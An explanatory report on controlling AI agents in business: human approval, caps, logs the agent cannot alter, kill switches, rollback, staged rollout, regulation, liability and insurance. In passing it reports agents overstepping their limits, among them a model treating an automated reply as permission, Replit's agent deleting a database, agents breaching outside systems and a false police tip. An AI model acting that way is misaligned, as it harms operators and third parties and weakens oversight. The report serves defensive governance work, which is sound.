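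Her screen should show the original invoice next to the order and the registered bank details. If it shows only the agent's summary, an agent that has misread the invoice will present its mistake as fact. Her approval should apply to one exact payment and lapse if any detail changes. Silence or an automatic reply should count as a refusal, because in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automated message as permission.

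An invoice that arrives on Friday evening may have to wait until Monday, which is usually harmless when the supplier allows 30 days for payment. An agent that blocks fraudulent card transactions cannot wait that long, so its operator has to rely more on other controls.

### Caps on time, spending and volume

Caps limit losses even if nobody notices a problem. The manufacturer's agent normally makes about 48 payments a working day, worth roughly $96,000. If the finance software caps payments at $120,000 a day and staff compare them with orders every evening, a runaway agent can pay out at most $120,000 before someone checks.

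A cap on running time reduces the risk from persistence, which OpenAI found gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An agent that has spent ten minutes searching for an order number has probably exhausted the sensible options, so the manufacturer can make it pass the invoice to a clerk at that point. A limit on what the agent can spend on the language model stops an endless loop from running up a large bill.

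Caps cause problems when the workload is uneven. If 90 invoices arrive on the last day of the month, some will have to wait or a manager must raise the limit. A manager who raises it every month without checking has in effect removed it. A cap also doesn't stop small, steady losses. An agent that overpays by $500 a day would cost the manufacturer about $10,500 a month and never come near $120,000.

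A company that caps each agent's spending also needs a limit on the total, because ten agents that can each spend $120,000 a day could together spend $1.2 million a day.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

A log lets staff reconstruct what an agent did if the agent could not edit it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends that companies rely on the records of the systems an agent acts on and treat the agent's own account as a claim to check. When the invoice agent pays a supplier, the finance software should record the payment where the agent has no permission to change it. Keeping such records is especially important if an outside vendor runs the agent, because the vendor then holds the record of the agent's reasoning and intermediate steps.

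The log should include refused requests. An agent that tries to open payroll files and fails has done no damage, but the attempt shows that something has gone wrong, and it may be the only warning the company gets.

Companies also need to keep logs for months. Parnes notes that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach involving its Gemini model. In each case, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the incident to examine.

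Rerunning an agent is a poor substitute for a log of what it did. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions.

Logs barely slow an agent down, but they take up storage and often contain confidential data that the company then has to protect. They also prevent nothing unless a person or program reads them. Automated monitoring costs money too. OpenAI said its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent of the computing needed to run the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company whose agent needs only simple checks on payments would probably pay much less.

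### How much damage an agent does before it stops

If an agent makes harmful changes at a steady rate, the number of them depends on how fast it works and how long it continues:

damage = rate × (detection time + stopping time)

Suppose an agent is wrongly changing 20 supplier records a second. If staff take 5 minutes to detect the problem and the agent stops 35 seconds later, it will have changed 20 × (300 + 35) = 6,700 records. In this case, faster detection would help more than a faster stop, because detecting the problem in 1 minute would save 4,800 records, while stopping the agent instantly once it was detected would save only 700.

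OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the work of models across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job receives an identification number and sends it with every request to a model. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone has stopped the job, the software rejects all further requests from it.

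OpenAI put the check in the software that runs its models because researchers constantly change the code of their own experiments. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop responding. This is the safer choice in a laboratory, but a company that copied it would lose all its agents whenever the permission service failed. Such an outage would be a serious problem for fraud detection, though a minor one for paying invoices.

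An ordinary company can't assume that its agent will stop in 35 seconds, because Control Room covers only OpenAI's research. ChatGPT and the models OpenAI sells to other companies have separate controls. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* notes that no independent body has published a check of the system. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

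The 35 seconds also leaves out the time people need to decide whether to stop the agent. Clubic reports that in the September incident, OpenAI's staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to cut off the experiment. An agent changing 20 records a second would have changed 18,000 before the alert and up to 180,000 afterwards. A company should time all three stages, from fault to alert, alert to decision, and decision to stop, and try to shorten the longest.

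### Kill switches

A company can stop an agent faster by letting software make the decision. The US standards agency NIST reported that workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. OpenAI lets a monitoring model stop research jobs by itself in severe cases. Users of OpenAI's long-running model can resume a paused session after a false alarm.

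False alarms are a reasonable price when a stop is cheap. In the earlier example of an agent sending a wrong payment every minute, an automatic breaker capped the loss at $6,000 instead of $60,000. Suppose that a needless stop costs the manufacturer $300 of clerks' time. If *q* is the share of alerts that are real, stopping automatically is worthwhile when

*q* × $54,000 > (1 − *q*) × $300,

which is true if *q* is above about 0.6 per cent. Even if only one alert in 100 is real, the manufacturer gains by stopping at once and investigating afterwards. The answer would be different for an agent whose absence does serious harm.

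On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched AI Kill Switch, which relies on a person to decide when to stop an agent. According to CrowdStrike, an administrator can use it to terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the organisation's network, with every action recorded. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products, including one from Trust3 AI that can also act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold.

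CrowdStrike promised somewhat more in its announcement than the product could do at launch. In a second release, CrowdStrike (2026) says the switch works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint" (the computer where the agent runs). It also argues there that tools limited to network traffic cannot detect an agent whose model runs on the local machine. A buyer with such agents should ask when the endpoint version will arrive.

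George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called agent safety a "massive market opportunity", according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. Parnes, whose company also sells security products, told Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". The calculation above supports his point when the stop is quick.

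Stopping an agent can also leave its work dangerously unfinished. CIOL notes that a research job can continue running after Control Room has cut it off from the model. If the invoice agent has already put 40 payments in the bank's queue, stopping the model will not remove them, so someone also has to cancel them.

Another gap is that the actions CrowdStrike lists do not include revoking keys at outside services. Participants in NIST's workshop also warned, according to ExecutiveGov, that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several tools. A leaked key can be expensive while it still works. Lebanon 24 reports that OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that their keys to AI providers had been exposed, and that users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and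 the account holder first has to know about the leak.

The manufacturer therefore needs a list of every credential its agent could have used, including any that belong to the services it connects to. The time staff take to compile the list and revoke those credentials is a useful measure of readiness. Staff should also check that the monitors, logs, allowlist and kill switch still work before they restart the agent. The US guidance recommends this check, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

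### Rollback and payments that cannot come back

Cassidy, in *Why AI agent recoverability is vital for business resilience*, argues that monitoring shows a company what an agent did and guardrails prevent some mistakes, but neither repairs the damage. He wants IT teams to be able to restore systems to a clean state within minutes. Cassidy works for Rubrik, which sells recovery tools, but the Replit and PocketOS cases support his basic point, since both companies got their data back from copies.

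The simplest rollback restores a whole database to an earlier copy. Suppose the manufacturer's agent starts corrupting supplier records at 10 a.m. and staff restore the 9 a.m. copy at noon. The 6,700 wrong changes disappear, but so does everything the clerks entered after 9 a.m. A company can avoid this loss by recording the old and new value of each entry and who changed it. Staff can then reverse only the agent's changes, provided the agent had its own identity. They still have to examine any record that a clerk edited after the agent did.

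The copies needed for rollback take up storage, need regular testing, and must be kept where the agent cannot reach them. Rollback also cannot unsend an email to the wrong supplier or undo a payment. The company can ask the bank to recall the payment, but may get nothing back if the recipient has moved the money on.

The manufacturer can reduce this problem by delaying the irreversible step. If the finance software holds each payment for 24 hours before sending it to the bank, a payment made on Monday can be cancelled until Tuesday. Most suppliers would never notice, because the manufacturer has 30 days to pay them. The delay helps only if someone checks the payments during those 24 hours, and a few urgent ones would need to skip the hold with a clerk's approval.

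### How many companies can stop their agents

Surveys suggest that companies find it easier to watch agents than to stop them. Frank Balonis, head of security at Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling access to data, reports the company's survey results in TechInformed. Between 56 and 59 per cent of organisations had adopted measures such as continuous monitoring and human oversight. Only 37 to 40 per cent had measures such as kill switches, network isolation and limits on what an agent can use data for. Six in ten could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent.

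The division between watching and stopping is less clear than these figures suggest. Balonis counts human oversight as watching, but a clerk who must approve a payment can stop it. He says that 55 per cent cannot isolate an AI system from the wider network, which fits his range of 37 to 40 per cent only if at least 5 per cent were unsure or could isolate their systems only partly. He claims that data access is the only layer where agents cannot get around controls. That claim matches what Kiteworks sells, and he offers no test of it.

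Fewer companies seem able to see what an agent is doing while it runs. TechVerda's summary of VentureBeat's findings puts the share at 21 per cent. The summary also includes the same 88 per cent incident figure as Gravitee, so VentureBeat may have combined several surveys. The 21 per cent can still be consistent with Kiteworks' higher numbers, because a company that reads its logs the next morning has monitoring but can't see what the agent is doing as it happens.

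If staff read the logs once a day, a fault goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. In that time, an agent making 20 changes a second could alter 864,000 records. A kill switch that works in 35 seconds would barely reduce that number, because staff wouldn't use it until they noticed the fault. A company with such an agent should improve detection or cap the number of changes the agent can make before it buys a faster way to stop it.

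Neither survey tested whether the controls worked. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Control Room or of the CrowdStrike and Microsoft products. In a proper test, an independent organisation would give the same agents the same tasks with and without the control. It would count the harmful actions that got through and the legitimate ones the control blocked, and measure how long each stop took. Until someone does this, a company has to rely on drills with its own agents, which are also more relevant to it.

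### Why one policy does not suit every agent

Gartner (2026) predicted that the average Fortune 500 company would have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Only 13 per cent of organisations thought they had the right governance for their agents. Organisations with so many agents may be tempted to write a single policy for all of them.

Gartner warns in its May release that applying the same rules to every agent can cause agents to fail. Strict rules slow down simple agents, while loose rules leave powerful ones without enough control. According to Gartner, companies are most likely to go wrong when they confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access. An agent that summarises public documents needs little more than a login, usage logs and basic testing, while one that pays suppliers on its own also needs continuous monitoring, automatic circuit breakers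 and a fast rollback.

Gartner's four levels of autonomy are a sensible starting point, but a company should classify an agent's access separately. Gartner recommends light controls at the lowest level, where agents can only read, because the risk is mainly inaccurate output and exposed data. That exposure could be disastrous if the agent can read every personnel file. A read-only agent with wide access may need stricter limits than one that can order office supplies up to $50.

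### A rollout in stages

The manufacturer could move its agent through four stages, which roughly follow Gartner's levels. The numbers in the table are examples. A serious error means a wrong supplier, amount or order.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Condition for moving up | Condition for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read invoices and orders, and show its matches to one clerk | 300 invoices in a row without a serious error | Any attempt to reach data outside its list: switch it off |
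| Drafting | Prepare a list of payments that a clerk enters herself | 1,000 drafts in a row without a serious error, and no harmful response to 60 doctored test invoices | Two serious errors within 100 drafts: return to read only |
| Acting with approval | Submit payments that a clerk must approve | 3,000 submissions in a row without a serious error, a drill that stops the agent and revokes its credentials within 5 minutes, and a successful test of the rollback | The clerk approves more than three of 60 planted wrong payments, or any payment goes out without approval: return to drafting |
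| Acting alone within limits | Pay registered suppliers up to $5,000 each and $120,000 a day | Wider limits require a new count | A payment outside the limits, an alert unresolved after 30 minutes, or a new model, tool or permission: return to approval |

The counts put an upper bound on the agent's error rate, by the rule of three, of 1 per cent after the first stage, 0.3 per cent after the second and 0.1 per cent after the third. At 1,000 invoices a month, the agent would take a little over four months to reach the last stage, and it would do useful work for most of that time. The manufacturer should also measure its clerks' error rate. If they make a serious mistake in 0.5 per cent of payments, it would be odd to keep the agent at the third stage until it is shown to be five times better than they are.

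A test that allows no errors will often fail good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the permitted maximum, has about a 22 per cent chance (0.9995^3000) of making 3,000 payments without an error. The manufacturer could decide in advance to allow one error in a longer run. The upper bound with one error is about 4.74/*n*, so the agent would need about 4,740 payments to show a rate below 0.1 per cent. Its chance of passing would rise to about 32 per cent, but it would spend nearly two more months under supervision. A company that wants good agents to pass more often has to accept an even longer trial or a looser limit.

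These counts are poor evidence about prompt injection, so the last stage also depends on the daily cap. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the manufacturer would expect one wrong payment a month, costing about $2,000. But it should grant the agent this authority only if it could survive losing $120,000 in a day.

VentureBeat's plan, as TechVerda describes it, takes 90 days. Companies list their agents and revoke shared keys in the first month, give agents separate identities and require approval for changes to data in the second, and isolate high-risk agents in the third. The steps are reasonable, but an agent could be changing data for a month before the company isolates it. The manufacturer would do better to isolate its agent before the agent submits any payments, and to use the results to decide when to give it more autonomy.

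Returning the agent to human approval has to be easy, or managers will find reasons to avoid it. The finance software can make the switch automatically when one of the conditions occurs. The manufacturer also has to keep enough clerks available for the 50 hours a month it takes to approve every payment.

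## What regulators, courts and insurers require

Outside rules can affect whether a company deploys, restricts or pauses its agents. Governments publish advice that a company may ignore, although a court might later ask why it did. Laws and supervisors impose duties backed by penalties. Contracts with vendors and insurers determine who pays for a loss and sometimes which controls a company must have. By late 2026, there was plenty of advice about agents, but most of the binding duties came from laws written for other purposes.

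### Advice: the guidance from six agencies

The broadest advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published on 1 May 2026. The six agencies come from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They group the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, so that one compromise does more damage.
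- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices at the start, such as checking an agent's permissions only when it is switched on.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates because they require restarts.
- Structural risks come from the links between agents and tools. One agent may invent an answer, and the next may accept it as fact.
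- Accountability risks arise when nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused an action, for example because three agents each handled part of a payment.

The agencies tell organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access and independence in phases. Organisations should evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to expand its authority and when to take it back. Until security practices and standards mature, they should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The agencies also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent. The manufacturer, for example, might get suppliers to put the order number in a fixed field so that a conventional program could match most invoices.

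A company that followed the advice literally would adopt agents more slowly and give them less authority, though the agencies do not ask anyone to withdraw agents or freeze rollouts. It would sometimes choose restriction even when full deployment had the higher expected value. In the earlier example with a $1 million incident, full deployment was worth $80,000 a month and restriction $30,000, so putting containment first would cost the manufacturer $50,000 a month. That could be sensible for a company that doubts its own estimates, and the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

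It is unclear how strict the advice is. The agencies recommend limiting agents to low-risk tasks, but they also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never attempt. The manufacturer could conclude that its agent should not handle payments at all, or that it may prepare them for a clerk to release.

The agencies' summaries differ too. The Australian Signals Directorate's website (2026) repeats the advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks, as does a blog post by the UK agency that New Business republished. The notices from the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and CISA (2026) omit it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) tells organisations to adopt agents "cautiously", a word missing from the same sentence in the Australian edition. These differences may be accidents of editing, but a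 company that read only the American notices would get milder advice.

The law firm Mayer Brown writes on Mondaq that the guidance is not legally binding but may influence regulators' expectations and industry standards. The firm suggests weighing the recommendations against the company's business priorities and risk tolerance. A company that departs from the recommendations would be wise to record its reasons at the time.

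### Advice: American practices for agents that exceed their limits

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing "super intelligence". An executive order had told US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

On the same day, Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported guidance from the same three agencies on securing sandboxes, or test environments. This is almost certainly the document that lists the ten practices, because Johnson quotes a sentence about testing controls with both people and AI systems that also appears in The Vanguard USA's account of those practices.

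The Five Eyes guidance came out more than five months before the October practices, although National Law Review calls the October document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents. Unlike the Five Eyes guidance, the October practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they can also apply to deployers.

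The practices follow the course of an incident:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare staff and the organisation |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Preserve evidence; stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming |
| Report | Inform affected parties; notify the government; share information with the public |

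Several of the agencies' recommendations concern the decision to pause. Work should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Before a restart, the operator should check that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it, and should record the risk it still accepts. The agencies therefore recommend conditional pauses after an incident rather than a general slowdown. If the manufacturer adopted this practice, its finance director would have to sign off on the remaining risk herself rather than leave it to the IT department.

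The document also defines a "control incident", in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. It could be a control incident if the invoice agent exceeded its payment limit on its own initiative, but not if hidden text in a fraudster's invoice caused the same payment, even though the money would be just as hard to recover.

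National Law Review expects the definition to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. A company should therefore check its contracts for the definition, because a vendor that promised compensation only for control incidents would owe nothing after a prompt injection.

The article, written by lawyers, also predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Some of them would be a poor benchmark for an accounts department. For example, the agencies advise operators to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but a manufacturer that rents its model has no access to them. It would be fairer to expect the manufacturer to keep logs and check its controls before a restart. Keeping logs can still conflict with privacy rules that require companies to delete personal data, so National Law Review recommends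 setting retention periods before an incident.

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the document neglects victims. By his account, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time. He is right that the practices do little to help a company protect itself from other people's agents. But the practices do call for operators to inform everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent only passed through them.

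MeriTalk reports that NIST will update its main incident-response publication and may add a part on harm from misuse or malfunction. That part would be closer to what happened at Replit and PocketOS.

### Duty: suspending a high-risk system in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

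The Act defines the relevant risks as those to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the manufacturer used an agent to screen job applicants and found that it was rejecting people because of their age, the company would have to suspend it, even if a calculation like the earlier one showed that the gain exceeded the expected loss. But Article 26 sets no test for resuming use, so the manufacturer would need to decide what evidence it wanted from the provider.

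Most business agents fall outside this duty. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the high-risk areas, which include recruitment and workforce management, creditworthiness, education, critical infrastructure, and pricing in life and health insurance. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the employment category covers monitoring staff, assigning tasks and deciding on promotion or dismissal. Paying invoices is not on the list, so an agent could empty the manufacturer's bank account without triggering the duty to suspend.

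The duty is also not yet enforceable. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500, these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

A transitional rule may even encourage companies to deploy agents sooner. High-risk systems already in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that introduced a hiring agent in November 2027 might avoid duties that would apply if it waited until January 2028. The exemption could be brief, because companies often change the model behind an agent, and a large enough change would bring the system under the Act.

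Some other duties already apply. A company that puts its own name on a chatbot must tell people they are dealing with AI, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The manufacturer may therefore need to add a line to its agent's emails asking suppliers for order numbers. The manufacturer must also take measures to develop its staff's understanding of AI. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* puts the maximum fine for breaching the transparency duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, that would be €30 million. The same provision of the Act covers deployers' duties under Article 26.

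National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause in regulation. That is correct, but none of the duties already in force would require the manufacturer to stop a misbehaving invoice agent.

When the duty to suspend does apply, good records will make it less disruptive to obey. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that cannot establish how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more than necessary.

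### Duties for banks, and Singapore's framework

Binding rules for banks already cover AI agents without naming them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, report major incidents, and plan how to leave suppliers that support critical functions. If an agent fails, the bank remains responsible for meeting its obligations, even when another company built or runs the agent.

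UK supervisors require banks to set a limit on how long each important service can be disrupted, and to stay within it. Suppose a bank sets a limit of 24 hours for customer payments, but its staff would need 30 hours to take over from an agent. The bank could not use its kill switch without risking a breach of the limit, so it would have to speed up the manual process or rely less on the agent. The requirement gives UK banks a legal reason to test their backup processes. Reuters reported that some US banks were doing such tests for their own reasons.

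A US rule adopted in 2021 gives banks 36 hours to notify their federal regulator once they determine that a serious enough computer-security incident has occurred. The rule could apply if an AI agent crippled a payment system, but probably not if it made a few wrong payments.

Supervisors also set expectations for models, which are not law but still carry weight. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority expects larger banks to list their models, rank them by risk, and have each one checked by people who did not build it. These principles date from 2023 and suit a credit-scoring formula better than an agent. A bank can test a formula once and then monitor it for drift, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, permissions and instructions.

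In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Its four parts cover assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and helping users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, like the Five Eyes guidance. It fits the invoice agent better than the EU Act does, because it considers what an agent can access and do rather than whether its task appears on a list.

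### Liability: who pays when an agent harms an outsider

An agent has no money and no legal personality, so an outsider it harms has to claim from a company or a person. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply even more strongly to an agent that a company had authorised to act, because the chatbot only gave information.

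California has made the same point by statute. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

That usually means proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for this in 1947. A company should take a precaution if the burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

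*B* < *P* × *L*

If a precaution lowers the probability of an incident without eliminating it, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose separate credentials for each agent would cost the manufacturer $15,000 a month and cut the monthly chance of an incident from 2 to 1 per cent. As in the earlier example, an incident would cost the manufacturer $1 million and its suppliers $5 million. If the manufacturer counts only its own loss, the expected saving is 0.01 × $1 million = $10,000 a month, which is too little to justify the credentials. A court applying Hand's test would also count the suppliers' loss, which raises the saving to $60,000. Because this exceeds the $15,000 cost, the manufacturer would be negligent if it did not adopt separate credentials.

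The prospect of paying can also change how the manufacturer deploys its agents. Let *s* be the share of their $5 million that the suppliers can expect to recover from it. With the figures used earlier, full deployment is then worth

$100,000 − 0.02 × ($1 million + *s* × $5 million) = $80,000 − *s* × $100,000

a month. Restricted deployment is worth $30,000, assuming that it prevents the suppliers' losses. The manufacturer gains by restricting its agents only if *s* is above one half.

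Victims may well recover less than half of their losses. They first have to find out whose agent harmed them, and two of the organisations that Claude breached had not noticed the breach. Suppliers would have to show that a fraudster got their bank details from the manufacturer rather than elsewhere. Many American courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed at intentional access, which is hard to prove when no person wanted the agent to break in.

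European law is somewhat more generous to individuals. Under data-protection law, people can claim compensation for harm from the unlawful handling of their personal data, whether an AI agent or an employee was at fault. A new EU product liability directive also treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was negligent. The directive covers harm such as injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not lost business income. A supplier that loses income would have to rely on a contract or on ordinary negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it.

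### Commercial terms: what vendor contracts leave out

If the manufacturer has to compensate its suppliers, it may try to recover the money from the agent's vendor. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid in the previous year and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the manufacturer pays $60,000 a year for its agent and a defect costs it $5 million, such a cap would limit recovery to $60,000, or 1.2 per cent of the loss. The suppliers never signed the contract, so the cap would not normally bind them, but they would have to prove their own case against the vendor.

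A low cap on a vendor's liability weakens its incentive to prevent harm, since most of the loss falls on its customers. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small manufacturer usually has to accept the standard ones. The manufacturer should therefore assume it will bear the loss itself when it decides how much authority to give the agent.

Companies may find it easier to obtain quick notice of incidents from vendors than a higher cap. Participants in a NIST workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov. National Law Review advises companies to check what their contracts require on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses). If a vendor learns on Monday that its agents are mishandling payments and tells customers on Friday, an agent limited to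 $120,000 a day in payments could pay out up to $480,000. A duty to give notice within 24 hours would cut that to $120,000.

### Investigations after the 2026 incidents

The main official investigations concern developers. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Australia has been looking into how an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal. These investigations have not settled who is liable for what.

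Investigators can demand internal documents that an outsider would struggle to obtain. If those documents showed that a developer had ignored warnings, victims might find it easier to prove negligence. State attorneys general and the FTC can also seek orders that require a company to change its practices.

The FTC can act against deployers that make deceptive claims, whatever technology they use. A company that promised customers that a person reviewed every refund, and then let an agent decide refunds alone, could face FTC action even if the agent made no mistakes. Congress has also considered new reporting duties, but the Senate bill that The Vanguard USA mentions would apply only to large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, which would have to report security incidents within 72 hours. It would not cover the manufacturer.

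### Commercial terms: insurance

Insurance can pay victims when a company cannot, but some insurers have moved to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms for US insurers. It introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for those other harms. Because insurers choose whether to add the exclusions, two companies with similar-looking policies may have very different cover.

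The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. It was written for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and professionals. A claim over a payment handled by an AI invoice agent could be excluded even if a clerk had approved the payment.

Many cyber policies cover a loss only if there was a breach of security. Replit's agent used access it already had when it deleted a database, so an insurer might argue that no breach took place. Some policies have become clearer, and in 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added terms that explicitly cover security failures caused by AI and fraudulent payment instructions that use deepfakes. The manufacturer should ask its insurer in writing whether it is covered if an agent makes a wrong payment unprompted, follows planted instructions, or damages another company's systems,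 at a minimum.

A few insurers sell cover for AI itself. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for agents that covers security, safety, reliability, accountability and data handling. Companies must have their agents tested to meet it. These insurers can require the kind of evidence that the Five Eyes agencies can only recommend.

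Whether insurance makes agents safer depends on how insurers price it. Take the example in which an incident costs the manufacturer and its suppliers $6 million under full deployment and $500,000 under restriction. Suppose the policy covers the whole cost and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss.

| Pricing | Full deployment | Restricted deployment | Better for the manufacturer |
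|---|---|---|---|
| Premium matches the risk | $100,000 − $120,000 = −$20,000 | $40,000 − $10,000 = $30,000 | Restricted |
| Same $60,000 premium for both | $100,000 − $60,000 = $40,000 | $40,000 − $60,000 = −$20,000 | Full |

The manufacturer has a reason to restrict its agent if the premium rises with the risk. A flat premium instead encourages full deployment and raises the cost of incidents for other policyholders. To price the risk correctly, an insurer needs to know what each agent can do and how often similar agents fail, but surveys of incidents are too inconsistent to supply those failure rates. Insurers can compensate with exclusions, low coverage limits or large deductibles.

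Insurers also worry about many losses happening at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from a single AI provider's mistake. An insurer can ask the manufacturer for better credentials, but those won't fix a fault in a model that all the insurer's other customers also use.

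### Harm that outsiders still bear

The manufacturer is most likely to bear the cost when the outsider has a contract with it. If its agent pays the wrong supplier, the manufacturer still owes the right one. Outsiders without a contract are in a much weaker position to recover their losses.

| Harm | Who should pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong supplier | The manufacturer, which still owes the debt | Small |
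| The agent leaks suppliers' bank details | The manufacturer, if it was negligent or broke data-protection law | Suppliers must trace the fraud to the leak |
| A hiring agent discriminates | The employer, under discrimination law | The EU duty to suspend is not yet enforceable |
| An agent under test breaks into a stranger's systems | The organisation running it, if the victim can prove fault | The victim may not know whose agent it was, or that it came at all |
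| A fault in one model harms the customers of 1,000 companies | Each deployer, and possibly the developer | Contract caps, AI exclusions and a shortage of money |

More insurance would help with the last case, and lawmakers could require it for agents with the power to do great harm, as many countries do for cars. Insurance would do little for a victim who cannot identify the source of the harm. Such victims need the organisation running the agent to notice what happened, keep the logs and tell the people affected. The October practices recommend all three, but no general rule on agents requires any of them, and a company that did none might face fewer claims than one that did them all.
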